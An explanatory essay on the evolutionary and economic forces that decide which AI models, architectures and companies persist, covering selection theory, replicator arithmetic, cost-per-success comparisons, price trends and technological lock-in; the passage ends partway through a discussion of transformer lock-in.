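# What determines which kinds of AI system survive and spread

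## What it means for an AI system to be selected

Developers have trained a very large number of artificial intelligence (AI) models since 2017, when researchers at Google published a neural-network design called the transformer. Companies sell these models as chatbots, coding agents, companions and components of other software. According to Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the public repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, and most of them descend from a few originals. Most will fall out of use. Several rival accounts explain what determines which models survive, but they are hard to compare until it is clear what kind of thing survives and what "selection" means for software.

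Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, relates them to one another (a step called attention), and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the developer stops training and freezes the weights, anyone who has the file containing them can copy the model exactly. Some developers publish this file, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. Developers and buyers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

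### What can survive

Survival can happen at five levels. An architecture is the design of a network, such as the transformer. A trained model is one network with fixed weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A lineage is a model together with the models that developers derive from it. They can do this by training the model further (fine-tuning), merging its weights with another model's, or training a new model on its output (distillation). A deployment form is a way of putting a model to use, such as a chatbot. The fifth level is the company that builds or sells the system.

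Whether an AI system has survived depends on whether one counts trained models, architectures, deployment forms or companies. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI launched the chatbot in November 2022. When OpenAI withdraws such a model, that model leaves the market, but the company remains and the chatbot continues with a newer model. The transformer architecture also survives, because the newer model is a transformer too. In other cases, a company that published its model's weights may go bankrupt while other people keep running and modifying the model, or a companion app may close while other customers still use its underlying model to write code.

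Withdrawal is also less final for a model than death is for an animal. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an online biology textbook, explains that under sexual reproduction an individual's combination of genes is temporary and only the separate gene variants last. A model's weights can be copied in full, so the developer can bring the model back if it kept the file.

In biological selection, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and so cause some replicators to be copied more than others. In AI, the weights correspond to the replicator. Customers encounter the weights only through a deployment form, with a price, an interface and a brand, and their reaction to it affects how many copies of the weights run.

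### The three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to later generations correlate. He later required only that the varying trait be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why the later wording is preferable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, average height rises in the next generation even if tallness brings no advantage from then on. The usual short form is therefore variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

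These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin notes that cultural inheritance would also work, and that scarcity isn't necessary either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still takes a rising share. This matters in a growing market, where an AI system can gain users every month while losing market share.

For AI systems the conditions look like this:

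- Variation: models differ in design, training data, cost and behaviour. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a textbook section that takes up Dan Hendrycks's use of Lewontin's conditions, expects this to continue because customers want different things.
- Heredity: a new model can take its weights from an older one or learn from the older one's output. Even a model that developers train from scratch usually inherits something, such as an architecture, a data set or a training recipe.
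- Differential reproduction: some models gain more users, more running copies and more descendants than others, and they do so partly because of how they differ.

Godfrey-Smith does not think a process stops being evolution because engineers vary their systems on purpose and people choose among them. Selection can act on deliberate variation, and biology has no deep theoretical divide between natural and artificial selection. He does concede that selection may explain less when the variation is not random. This matters for AI because, if developers could foresee exactly what would sell and built only that, their foresight would explain most of the outcome, and competition among finished systems would explain little.

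Lewontin thought the conditions for selection could apply to molecules, cells, populations and whole communities, and that selection at two levels can pull in opposite directions. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell suppress the normal ones, but a mould left with only the abnormal kind dies. A similar conflict could arise in AI if a rival distilled a company's model into a cheap copy, because the model's lineage would gain users while the company lost them. Lewontin also complained that biologists had a great deal of theory about selection above and below the individual but almost no direct evidence for it. Similarly, even if architectures or companies could be units of selection, we would still need evidence that selection explains why any particular one succeeded.

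### Training a model is not selection among models

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network to reduce error. This can look like selection, but there is no population whose members leave more or fewer copies. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls this process "developmental optimisation" and treats it as part of how a parent lineage produces an offspring lineage. In his account, the units of selection are whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, deploy, keep, distil into successors or abandon.

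In his table of correspondences, the trained model is the organism. Fine-tuning, distillation and training a next generation count as reproduction, and changes to the architecture or training data count as mutation. The spread of a technique such as attention from one laboratory to another counts as horizontal transfer, the biologists' term for genes passing between organisms other than by descent. In this scheme an architecture is closer to a gene than to an organism, because it can spread between companies that share no weights and can outlast every model that has used it.

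Training and selection can also favour different things. Basic training optimises a model to predict the next token. Developers then choose which lineages to keep and build on using benchmarks, results in deployment and users' preferences. Dalla Riva observes that the validity of a proof or the correctness of a program may affect next-token statistics only slightly, yet an evaluation can sharply separate valid proofs from invalid ones and correct programs from incorrect ones. A model could therefore be optimal by its training objective and still not be one that developers choose to build on.

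The table equates fitness with performance across many benchmarks, which makes the mathematics easier but assumes an answer to a disputed question. Dalla Riva also presents the population theory as conditional, and finds its assumptions more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial markets. He ran one such experiment with very small transformers, in which selection weakly but persistently lowered the population's average risk (a measure of error). Chance fluctuations around that trend were about as large as sampling theory predicts, with 96% falling within the band that should contain 95%.

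### Chance, persistence and spread

Fluctuations of that kind are drift, a change in shares that is due to chance and not to traits. Gilestro illustrates it with rare surnames, which vanish from small villages although nobody selects against them. The size of the population matters a great deal. In the basic model of drift each generation is a random sample of n from the one before, and the expected diversity after t generations is

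H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t

where H is the probability that two random draws differ. Suppose that ten laboratories choose an architecture each round by copying, at random, one of the previous round's choices. After ten rounds about 35% of the original diversity remains, on average, and no architecture was better than any other. With a thousand laboratories 99% would remain. This is only an illustration, as laboratories do not choose at random. Still, far fewer organisations choose an architecture for a very large model than choose a chatbot, so chance probably has more room at the level of architectures.

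An uneven outcome is thus not enough to establish selection. Godfrey-Smith proposes that selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction. This test excludes pure accident and traits that spread only because they accompany something useful. If the companies with the most money and the best sales channels all happened to adopt one architecture, its share would grow even if the design contributed nothing, and selection would be acting on money and sales channels. Market shares alone are not enough to tell whether the design contributed. Determining that requires comparing cases where the design differs but everything else is roughly the same.

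Persistence is also different from spread. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which nobody reproduces, but type A's share rises because type B dies of disease faster. He is inclined to treat such culling as part of natural selection but not a complete case of it, though he sees little point in drawing a sharp border. For AI systems, it makes sense to count both persistence and spread, since a model may keep its users for years without anyone building on it, or lose them quickly but have hundreds of models built from it. A suitable definition of selection for AI is a change in the shares of competing forms that happens because their traits make some persist or spread more than others.

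The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so daily and type B every second day. A's numbers double each day, while B's grow by a factor of about 1.41. A laboratory that derives two successors from each of its models every six months has the same kind of advantage over one that takes a year. Fitness is therefore best understood as the rate at which a form's use or number of copies grows in a given environment.

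### The replicator rule

With fitness as a rate, the arithmetic of competition is short. Take a newcomer and a rival, and let W₁ and W₂ be their monthly growth factors, so that 1.1 means growth of 10% a month. The replicator rule is that the ratio of the two forms' shares is multiplied each month by the ratio of their growth factors. If p is the newcomer's share and q the rival's, then

p(next) / q(next) = (W₁ / W₂) × (p / q)

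The total size of the market cancels out. A newcomer that grows 10% a month against a rival at a standstill gains share exactly as fast as one that grows 65% against a rival's 50%, because 1.65 divided by 1.5 is also 1.1. Applying the rule month after month and solving for time gives the formula in LibreTexts:

t = log[(p(t) × q(0)) / (q(t) × p(0))] / log(W₁ / W₂)

Suppose the newcomer starts with 10% of use, so the ratio of its share to its rival's is 1 to 9. For the newcomer to reach 90%, that ratio must rise to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. If the newcomer's monthly growth factor is 1.1 times its rival's, this takes log 81 / log 1.1, or about 46 months. If it is 1.3 times its rival's, this takes about 17 months.

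| Months elapsed | Newcomer's share, growth factor 1.1 times the rival's | Newcomer's share, growth factor 1.3 times the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 16% | 35% |
| 12 | 26% | 72% |
| 24 | 52% | 98% |
| 48 | 92% | over 99% |

In both columns, the newcomer's share follows an S-shaped curve. With the smaller advantage, it gains less than one percentage point in the first month and about 2.4 points in a month when the two have equal shares, although its relative advantage never changes. A small share early on is therefore weak evidence that a form is losing. The starting share also matters a lot. If the newcomer with the smaller advantage starts at 1% instead of 10%, it needs about 71 months to reach 90%.

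The calculation's most important assumption is that the environment stays constant, because a form's fitness depends on its surroundings. *Models of Selection*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, describes a 1990 experiment by Dykhuizen and Dean on two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed in how they process lactose. The logarithm of the ratio of the strains followed a straight line over time, as the rule predicts, but the experimenters found no significant difference in fitness when glucose was the limiting nutrient. Lewontin reports a starker case among self-copying RNA molecules. With an inhibiting chemical present, a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes; without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. By the replicator rule, the ratio of mutant to original grows by about 19% each minute when the chemical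 is present and stays constant when it is absent.

Conditions for AI systems are less steady than those in the test tube. Prices, competitors and laws all change over a period like forty-six months, which is roughly the time from ChatGPT's launch to the end of September 2026. The rule also ignores drift and assumes that each form produces only its own kind, which fails when developers merge two models into one. It further assumes that growth factors do not depend on shares, so being popular already does not make a form grow faster. Dalla Riva counts strong dependence on shares and rapid change in the environment among the serious failures of his own model, because they alter where the population is heading as well as how quickly it gets there.

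The rule doesn't specify where the growth factors come from, and there are five competing views. The first is that buyers' costs and needs decide, so share goes to whatever does a customer's job well enough at the lowest cost. The second is that early adoption decides, because people and companies build around what others already use and then find it hard to leave. The third is that tests decide, because developers and buyers keep the systems that score well and drop the rest. The fourth is that rare shocks, such as a ban, an accident or a collapse in funding, determine what remains by removing many systems at once. Finally, some expect AI systems to come to drive their own selection, as their behaviour increasingly determines which systems people or other machines copy.

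## The view that buyers' costs and needs decide

On the economic view, a form's growth factor depends on its full cost to buyers, which includes the price, the time they spend checking the result and the damage from mistakes. A form disappears when it no longer has the lowest full cost for any job.

This view is strongest where buyers repeat a task many times and pay for each use. Many companies have their own software send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and they pay by the token. Over many requests, a small difference in cost per request adds up to a large difference in the monthly bill. The view doesn't require every buyer to calculate this, because a company that keeps overpaying has less to spend the following year than a competitor that doesn't.

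### Cheaper computation and general methods

Over the long run, the argument also applies to methods of building AI. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into a program instead, because that produces results within the span of a project. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as fields where the general methods still proved more effective.

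Sutton's economic explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so anyone who treats the amount available as fixed will underrate a method that improves with more of it. Suppose a hand-built program costs a company $10,000 a year in specialists' time, and a general method could do the same job with $1 million of computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 30% a year for the fall in AI hardware costs. At that rate, the general method would cost no more than the hand-built program after about 13 years. If better algorithms also divide the computation it needs by three each year, which is roughly the paper's estimate for recent language models, that would take a little over three years.

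The hand-built program wins in the meantime, and thirteen years is far longer than most trained models stay on the market, so the bitter lesson is a poor guide to what a company will buy next quarter. It also doesn't predict which general method will succeed, since the transformer and its main competitors all learn from data and improve with more computation. Sutton's argument is much better at explaining why hand-written rules lost to neural networks than why one neural network would lose to another.

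### Why industries lose most of their producers

The economist Steven Klepper made a related argument about companies. Research that makes a product cheaper to produce costs the same however many units a company sells, so a large producer can spread the expense over more sales. Suppose $10 million of engineering work would cut the cost of answering a query by a tenth of a cent. A company that answers 20 billion queries a year would save $20 million a year, while one that answers 5 billion would save only $5 million and lose money on the work in its first year. The larger company does the research, cuts its costs and grows further, until its smaller rivals cannot match its prices. Economists call the resulting fall in the number of firms a shakeout.

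A growing market does not protect the companies in it from a shakeout. American tyre makers went through a severe one. *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, a study of the industry, counts 157 firms producing car tyres in 1917. Another 249 entered by 1922, when the number of firms peaked at 278, so well over a hundred must have left during the boom. The exit rate then nearly tripled and the number of firms fell sharply, even though the industry's output grew strongly until 1929.

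Economists disagree about what caused the wave of exits from the tyre industry. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* fits a model to the industry and attributes the exits to one invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine for mixing rubber. By its account, the firms that failed were those that could not use the new technology. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) compares tyres with automobiles, televisions and penicillin. According to AcaWiki's summary, the study found that individual innovations rarely stood out from the general advance, that industry leaders dominated innovation, and that early entrants generally came to dominate all four products. The evidence mostly favoured some form of increasing returns to research, though no theory fitted every industry.

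The parallel with AI is good in one respect, because training a large model is a fixed cost that a company with more customers can spread more thinly. But each tyre producer had to pay for its own improvements, whereas any company with suitable hardware can serve an open-weight model without having paid to train it. Open-weight models therefore let small sellers survive a little longer than Klepper's argument would suggest, provided that somebody keeps paying for the training. A shakeout also removes companies, but their product can survive, as the pneumatic tyre did, with higher sales than before.

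Shakeouts are not universal either. In his slides *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper called lasers the "exception that proves the rule". His theory suggests why there could be exceptions. If surgeons and factories need different kinds of laser, research on one kind does not increase sales of the other, so a large producer has less of an advantage. How many AI producers survive may depend on how similar their customers' needs are.

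### The cost of a success

A price list does not show which system is cheapest for a given job, because attempts fail and buyers have to find the failures. Let c be the price of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, p the probability that it succeeds and L the loss from a failure. Each attempt costs c + v, plus an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If the buyer repeats failed attempts and each has the same chance of success, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success. The full cost per success is therefore

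(c + v + (1 − p)L) / p

Compare a system that charges $1 and succeeds 95% of the time with one that charges $0.10 and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Cost of checking | Loss per failure | $1 system, 95% success | $0.10 system, 70% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1.05 | $0.14 |
| $2 | $0 | $3.16 | $3.00 |
| $2 | $5 | $3.42 | $5.14 |
| $2 | $20 | $4.21 | $11.57 |

When checking and failure cost nothing, the cheap system has a more than sevenfold cost advantage. A checking cost of $2 almost eliminates that advantage, and the more reliable system then becomes the better buy if a failure costs more than about 42 cents. In the last row, the seller of the cheap system would have to pay the customer about $5 per attempt to win them back. Both systems can therefore survive in the same market, with the cheap one serving buyers who can discard a bad result at no cost and the more reliable one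 serving the rest.

A success rate of 70% is realistic for current systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, fail roughly one attempt in three on structured benchmarks. A cheaper setting can also fail more often. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five software problems at different levels of "thinking effort", meaning how much text the model generates while working on a problem. On one problem, an agent given only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With the $2 and $20 figures above, high effort would be the better bargain even at $24 per attempt, and even if low-effort attempts were free.

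That was an extreme case, however. On most of the five problems, the success rate was close to its maximum at every level of effort, so a buyer gained little by paying for more. Even on the difficult problem, agents succeeded 99.6% of the time when they received a structured description of the task instead of the raw report. The success rate in the formula depends on the system, the task and the instructions together, so a buyer can sometimes raise it without changing the system.

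The formula also understates the cost of unreliable systems because it gives a second attempt the same chance of success as the first. If the cheap system fails on the same 30% of tasks every time, repetition only adds to the bill, and the buyer needs another system or a person for those tasks. The checks may miss errors too.

The success rate that matters is the one on the buyer's own work. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported testing six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Checking the output is also likely to be a large part of the buyer's costs. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models, the most capable available, cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks that they complete half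 the time. At that price, an attempt costs much less than paying a person to check it, even if checking takes only a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task.

### How prices have fallen

If cost decides which systems survive, rapid changes in cost should produce rapid turnover. Prices have changed rapidly, though the size of the change depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for the larger number of tokens that newer models generate. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

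Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of about 12 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for a benchmark of software repairs is also a factor of about 5, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

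In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores and estimated how the price of a token changed at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, but it did not fall in the last seven months. Other defensible capability scales gave central estimates from 29% to 59%. Much of the gap between Zhu's figure and the others arises because Gundlach and colleagues followed the best bargains, while Zhu's index also covers expensive and mediocre models.

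How prices fell matters more to which systems survive than the exact rate. Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at about the same price, and it came in jumps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5. Sellers and their rivals release new models, and mostly do not cut the prices of old ones to keep them competitive. Competition on cost therefore shortens the life of individual trained models, though the company and the lineage can carry on.

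Buyers ultimately pay for finished work, and the evidence on how its price is changing is in dispute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The underlying study, by Emberson and Roodman, uses the cheapest combination of model and setting that reaches each level of performance. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew the first version's result in the revised paper of November 2026. Of the three current estimates in that paper, one shows a fall and two show a rise, and all three intervals include no change. The main difficulty is that the counts of tokens per task come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. These data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold figure.

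Meanwhile, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The best models are larger and generate much more text before they answer. This rise is compatible with falling prices at any fixed level of performance, and the cost-per-success formula predicts it if some customers lose a great deal when a system fails. These figures are prices on offer, not purchases, so they don't show how customers divide their tokens and money between cheap and expensive models.

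### Buyers who want different things

If failure costs some buyers more than others, more than one kind of system may survive. Gundlach and colleagues found such a division in November 2025, with open-weight models offering most of the best deals at low and medium cost and closed models scoring highest. Among open-weight models, dense networks, which use all their weights for every token, were the most economical at the lowest scores. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token, did better at higher scores. The researchers caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have benefited from other improvements.

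Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, turn the idea into a formula. They score each system from 0 to 1 on four properties: capability (C), the trust that institutions place in it (T), affordability (A) and compliance with a country's requirements, such as keeping data within its borders (S). A buyer gives each property a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the system's fitness for that buyer is

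F = w_C × C + w_T × T + w_A × A + w_S × S

In the paper's examples, a regulated European bank gives trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley start-up gives capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30. The remaining weights and the scores in the table are invented. The frontier model has a capability of 1 because the paper measures capability relative to the frontier.

| | Capability | Trust | Affordability | Compliance | Fitness for start-up | Fitness for bank |
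|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's weights | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Bank's weights | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | | |
| Frontier model | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Small local model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The start-up chooses the frontier model and the bank chooses the small one, so both survive. This much is plausible, but a weighted sum lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another, and some requirements can't be traded off this way. If the law forbids a bank to send its data abroad, the bank can't use a model that requires it to, however capable the model is.

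The paper's bolder claim is that fitness rises with a model's size up to some middling point and then declines. Size here means the number of weights, N, and the formula becomes

F(N) = w_C [1 − (N_c/N)^α] + w_T T₀ e^(−βN^γ) + w_A (N_r/N)^δ Φ + w_S σ

The terms again stand for capability, trust, affordability and compliance. N_c and N_r are reference sizes, T₀ is the starting level of trust, Φ adjusts for the numerical precision at which the model runs, and σ is the compliance score. The exponents α and δ set how fast capability and affordability change with size, and β and γ do the same for trust. Baciak and colleagues place the best size at about 140 billion weights for the start-up, 45 billion for the regulated European institution and 23 billion for an emerging-market government with a small budget.

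These numbers depend on a decline in trust that nobody has measured. Capability rises slowly in the formula. With the paper's α of 0.076, a model ten times larger closes only about 16% of the remaining gap to perfect capability. Higher running costs alone do not produce a best size in the middle if cost per query is roughly proportional to size (δ near 1). Without the trust term, fitness first falls as affordability drops and then rises as capability continues to improve, so the best model is either the smallest or the largest. The compliance term does not depend on size, so the peak in the middle comes from the assumption that trust decays exponentially as models grow. Even with that assumption, fitness rises again at very large sizes, once there is hardly any trust or affordability left to lose.

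Trust might decline with size because larger models can have more unexpected abilities and may be harder for auditors to examine. But the paper leaves full calibration to future work, and its evidence doesn't isolate the effect of size. For example, it cites a finding that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had no measurable effect on profit, which doesn't compare large models with small ones. One of its own cases, the Indian company Sarvam AI, also fits the formula badly. Sarvam built models of 30 and 105 billion weights for India's official languages, both above the 23 billion that the formula recommends for a cost-constrained emerging market, though they are mixture-of-experts models and so cost less to run than their size suggests.

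In a second formula in the paper, trust in a model is the product of its probabilities of getting through each setting without a serious incident, so trust falls as the number of settings grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per setting, trust would be 37% after a thousand settings and below 1% after five thousand. The paper applies this reasoning to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly interactions. If each counted as a setting, trust would be practically zero even at a risk of one in a million, yet ChatGPT reached that scale because people kept using it.

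Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if incidents are independent. But copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so failures tend to cluster, and a developer can often correct a flaw in every copy at once. The product is also the chance that nothing has gone wrong anywhere, a much stricter standard than customers apply when deciding whether to trust a supplier.

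Baciak and colleagues conclude that several small specialised models working together can beat a frontier model in most institutions. Their formula multiplies such a system's fitness by a factor that is never less than 1, so coordination can never lower fitness. This is doubtful, because one program can pass an error on to another. They acknowledge that their main example of successful coordination, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, runs on a frontier model, and that the decisive comparison has yet to be made. Two of the three authors work for a company, Ekta Inc., which is another reason for someone else to make that comparison.

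The idea that different buyers sustain different forms is simpler. It requires only lasting differences in what buyers need, not a best size or a theory of trust. But it applies more to trained models and deployment forms than to architectures. Different needs can keep many models and deployment forms in use while nearly all of them share one architecture. Baciak and colleagues observe that most of the models built for national purposes are still transformers with similar training methods.

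More price data will not make the economic view testable, because "full cost" can include anything a buyer might care about. If a company stays with an expensive model, defenders of the view can always say that the company must value something about it, so no purchase could count against the view. To test it, researchers would have to measure checking costs, failure rates and losses before the buyer chooses. Some existing evidence does not fit the view easily. Zhu cites work by Demirer and colleagues that found wide price differences between models of comparable capability, using usage data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The more expensive models may be faster or more dependable in ways that benchmarks miss. Or their customers may stay, even though switching would save them money, because they built their software and habits around the model they chose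 first.

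## The view that early adoption decides

Lock-in occurs when a form persists because people already use it, even where an alternative would serve as well or better. A small example is a company that stays with an expensive model because its software depends on it. Under the replicator rule, a form's growth factor doesn't depend on its share, but on the early-adoption view it does, because each new user makes the form more attractive to the next. Users discover its faults, suppliers write software for it and workers learn to use it.

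### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes one permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A technology's value to a customer has a fixed part, which reflects the customer's tastes or circumstances, and a part that grows with the number of customers who have already adopted it.

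Suppose customers choosing between A and B value the one they prefer at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 to its value. A lead of four adopters is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, which offsets the difference in taste. If the first five customers all prefer A, then A is worth 8 + 5 × 0.5 = 10.5 to someone who prefers B, while B is still worth only 10. That customer chooses A, which extends its lead, and so does everyone who comes later.

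The same ten customers can therefore produce very different markets:

| Order of arrival | Adopters of A | Adopters of B |
|---|---|---|
| Five who prefer A, then five who prefer B | 10 | 0 |
| Five who prefer B, then five who prefer A | 0 | 10 |
| Alternating | 5 | 5 |

Until one option leads by five, each new customer is equally likely to choose either one, so the lead changes by one at random. On average, it takes 25 customers for one option to get that far ahead. An option that wins the first customer has a 60% chance of capturing the market, and a lead of three raises this to 80%. Even someone who knew every customer's tastes could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which the customers arrived.

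In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur adds that small subsidies stop working once the market has locked in. In the example, a subsidy of 1 would be enough to win back customers who prefer B when A leads by 5, but it would take more than 8 when A leads by 20.

Chance matters more when each adopter adds a larger benefit. Suppose that 55% of customers prefer A. With a benefit of 0.5 per adopter, B still captures the market about 27% of the time. If each adopter adds only 0.05, the market still locks in, but an option needs a lead of 41 adopters before everyone follows. By then the majority's preference has almost always prevailed, and B wins only about three times in ten thousand.

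Adoption doesn't always raise a technology's value. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of adoption level off before either has a decisive lead.

Arthur's other assumptions fit architectures better than trained models. He assumes that the technologies are open to everyone, so no owner can cut the price to win customers, and that each adopter chooses only once. Laboratories can use the transformer without paying for it, and a laboratory that has built its tools around one architecture rarely switches to another. But the owner of a closed model can offer discounts, and its API customers can reconsider their choice every month.

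### The hardware lottery

An AI method can also benefit from earlier customers who had no interest in AI. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks, which have many layers, took about three more decades to gain wide acceptance. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, and the ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions largely in sequence. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at this parallel work. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that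 recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, languages that suited hand-written logical rules but made neural networks awkward to build. This history qualifies Sutton's argument that methods that can use more computation win in the long run, since much depends on which kind of computation is easy to do at the time.

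Hooker's more recent case is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. Its inventors introduced unusual operations to correct weaknesses in standard networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, which reported that these operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, because those chips specialise in multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as the standard one but runs them at a tenth of the speed. Each experiment then takes five times as long, so a researcher with a fixed budget can run only a fifth as many.

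Chip makers build for models that already have customers because a new chip is a risky investment. Hooker puts the cost of one at $30 million to $80 million and the development time at two to three years, and the chip pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Building chips for established models makes those models cheaper to run, which attracts more customers to them.

The capsule case shows that an unusual design can be slow on existing chips, but not that capsule networks would have won on better ones. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can create a market for new hardware by writing algorithms for it before it is widely available.

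A good fit with hardware is also not always luck. The transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs. On the economic view, this fit is an ordinary cost advantage. The two views disagree about whether another architecture would be cheaper today if engineers had spent as much money and effort on it.

### Dominant designs

Research on older industries suggests that this concentration on one design is normal. In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design, a form of a product that most producers eventually adopt. Before it emerges, companies compete with different versions of the product. Afterwards they focus on making much the same thing more cheaply, often with specialised equipment that makes it expensive to depart from the design.

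Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman tested a version of this idea in 1990 on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). They found that a technological breakthrough started a period of competing variants, and that a single standard generally followed when patents weren't a significant factor. Sales always peaked after the standard emerged. The original form of the breakthrough never became the standard, and the standard lagged behind the industry's best technology.

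The earliest version doesn't necessarily win. The 2017 transformer had one half that processed the input and another that produced the output, but most of today's chatbot models keep only the second half. Being ahead when suppliers and customers start to commit seems to help, and that may be several years after the invention.

However, three industries are a small sample, and none resembles a market in which the product can be copied at almost no cost. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the research on dominant designs and argued that it had to solve conceptual and empirical problems before anyone could determine the designs' precise causal role. One difficulty is that researchers usually recognise a dominant design only after it has won, when it is easy to find reasons why it had to win.

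### The light-water reactor

In nuclear power, a worse technology may have won. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) reports that experts considered this design inferior to others and attributes its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. The United States Navy had chosen it for submarines, so engineers already had years of experience with it when a civilian market appeared, and other designs couldn't catch up.

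Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. The article also describes pressurised-water reactors, the main type of light-water reactor, as still dominant among plants under construction.

Cowan's case resembles that of GPUs, because in both a customer with a different purpose paid for the early development. But a naval programme is not really one of the small chance events in Arthur's model. Governments also led the development of reactors, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when private customers choose freely. And it is hard to establish decades later that the winning design was inferior, because nobody knows how good the gas-cooled reactor would be after the same investment.

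### What already surrounds today's models

For AI architectures, the equivalent of the Navy's engineering experience is the stock of chips and software that suits transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to this stock and warns that the industry could commit further to transformers and neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run. Its example is text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it, instead of adding one token at a time.

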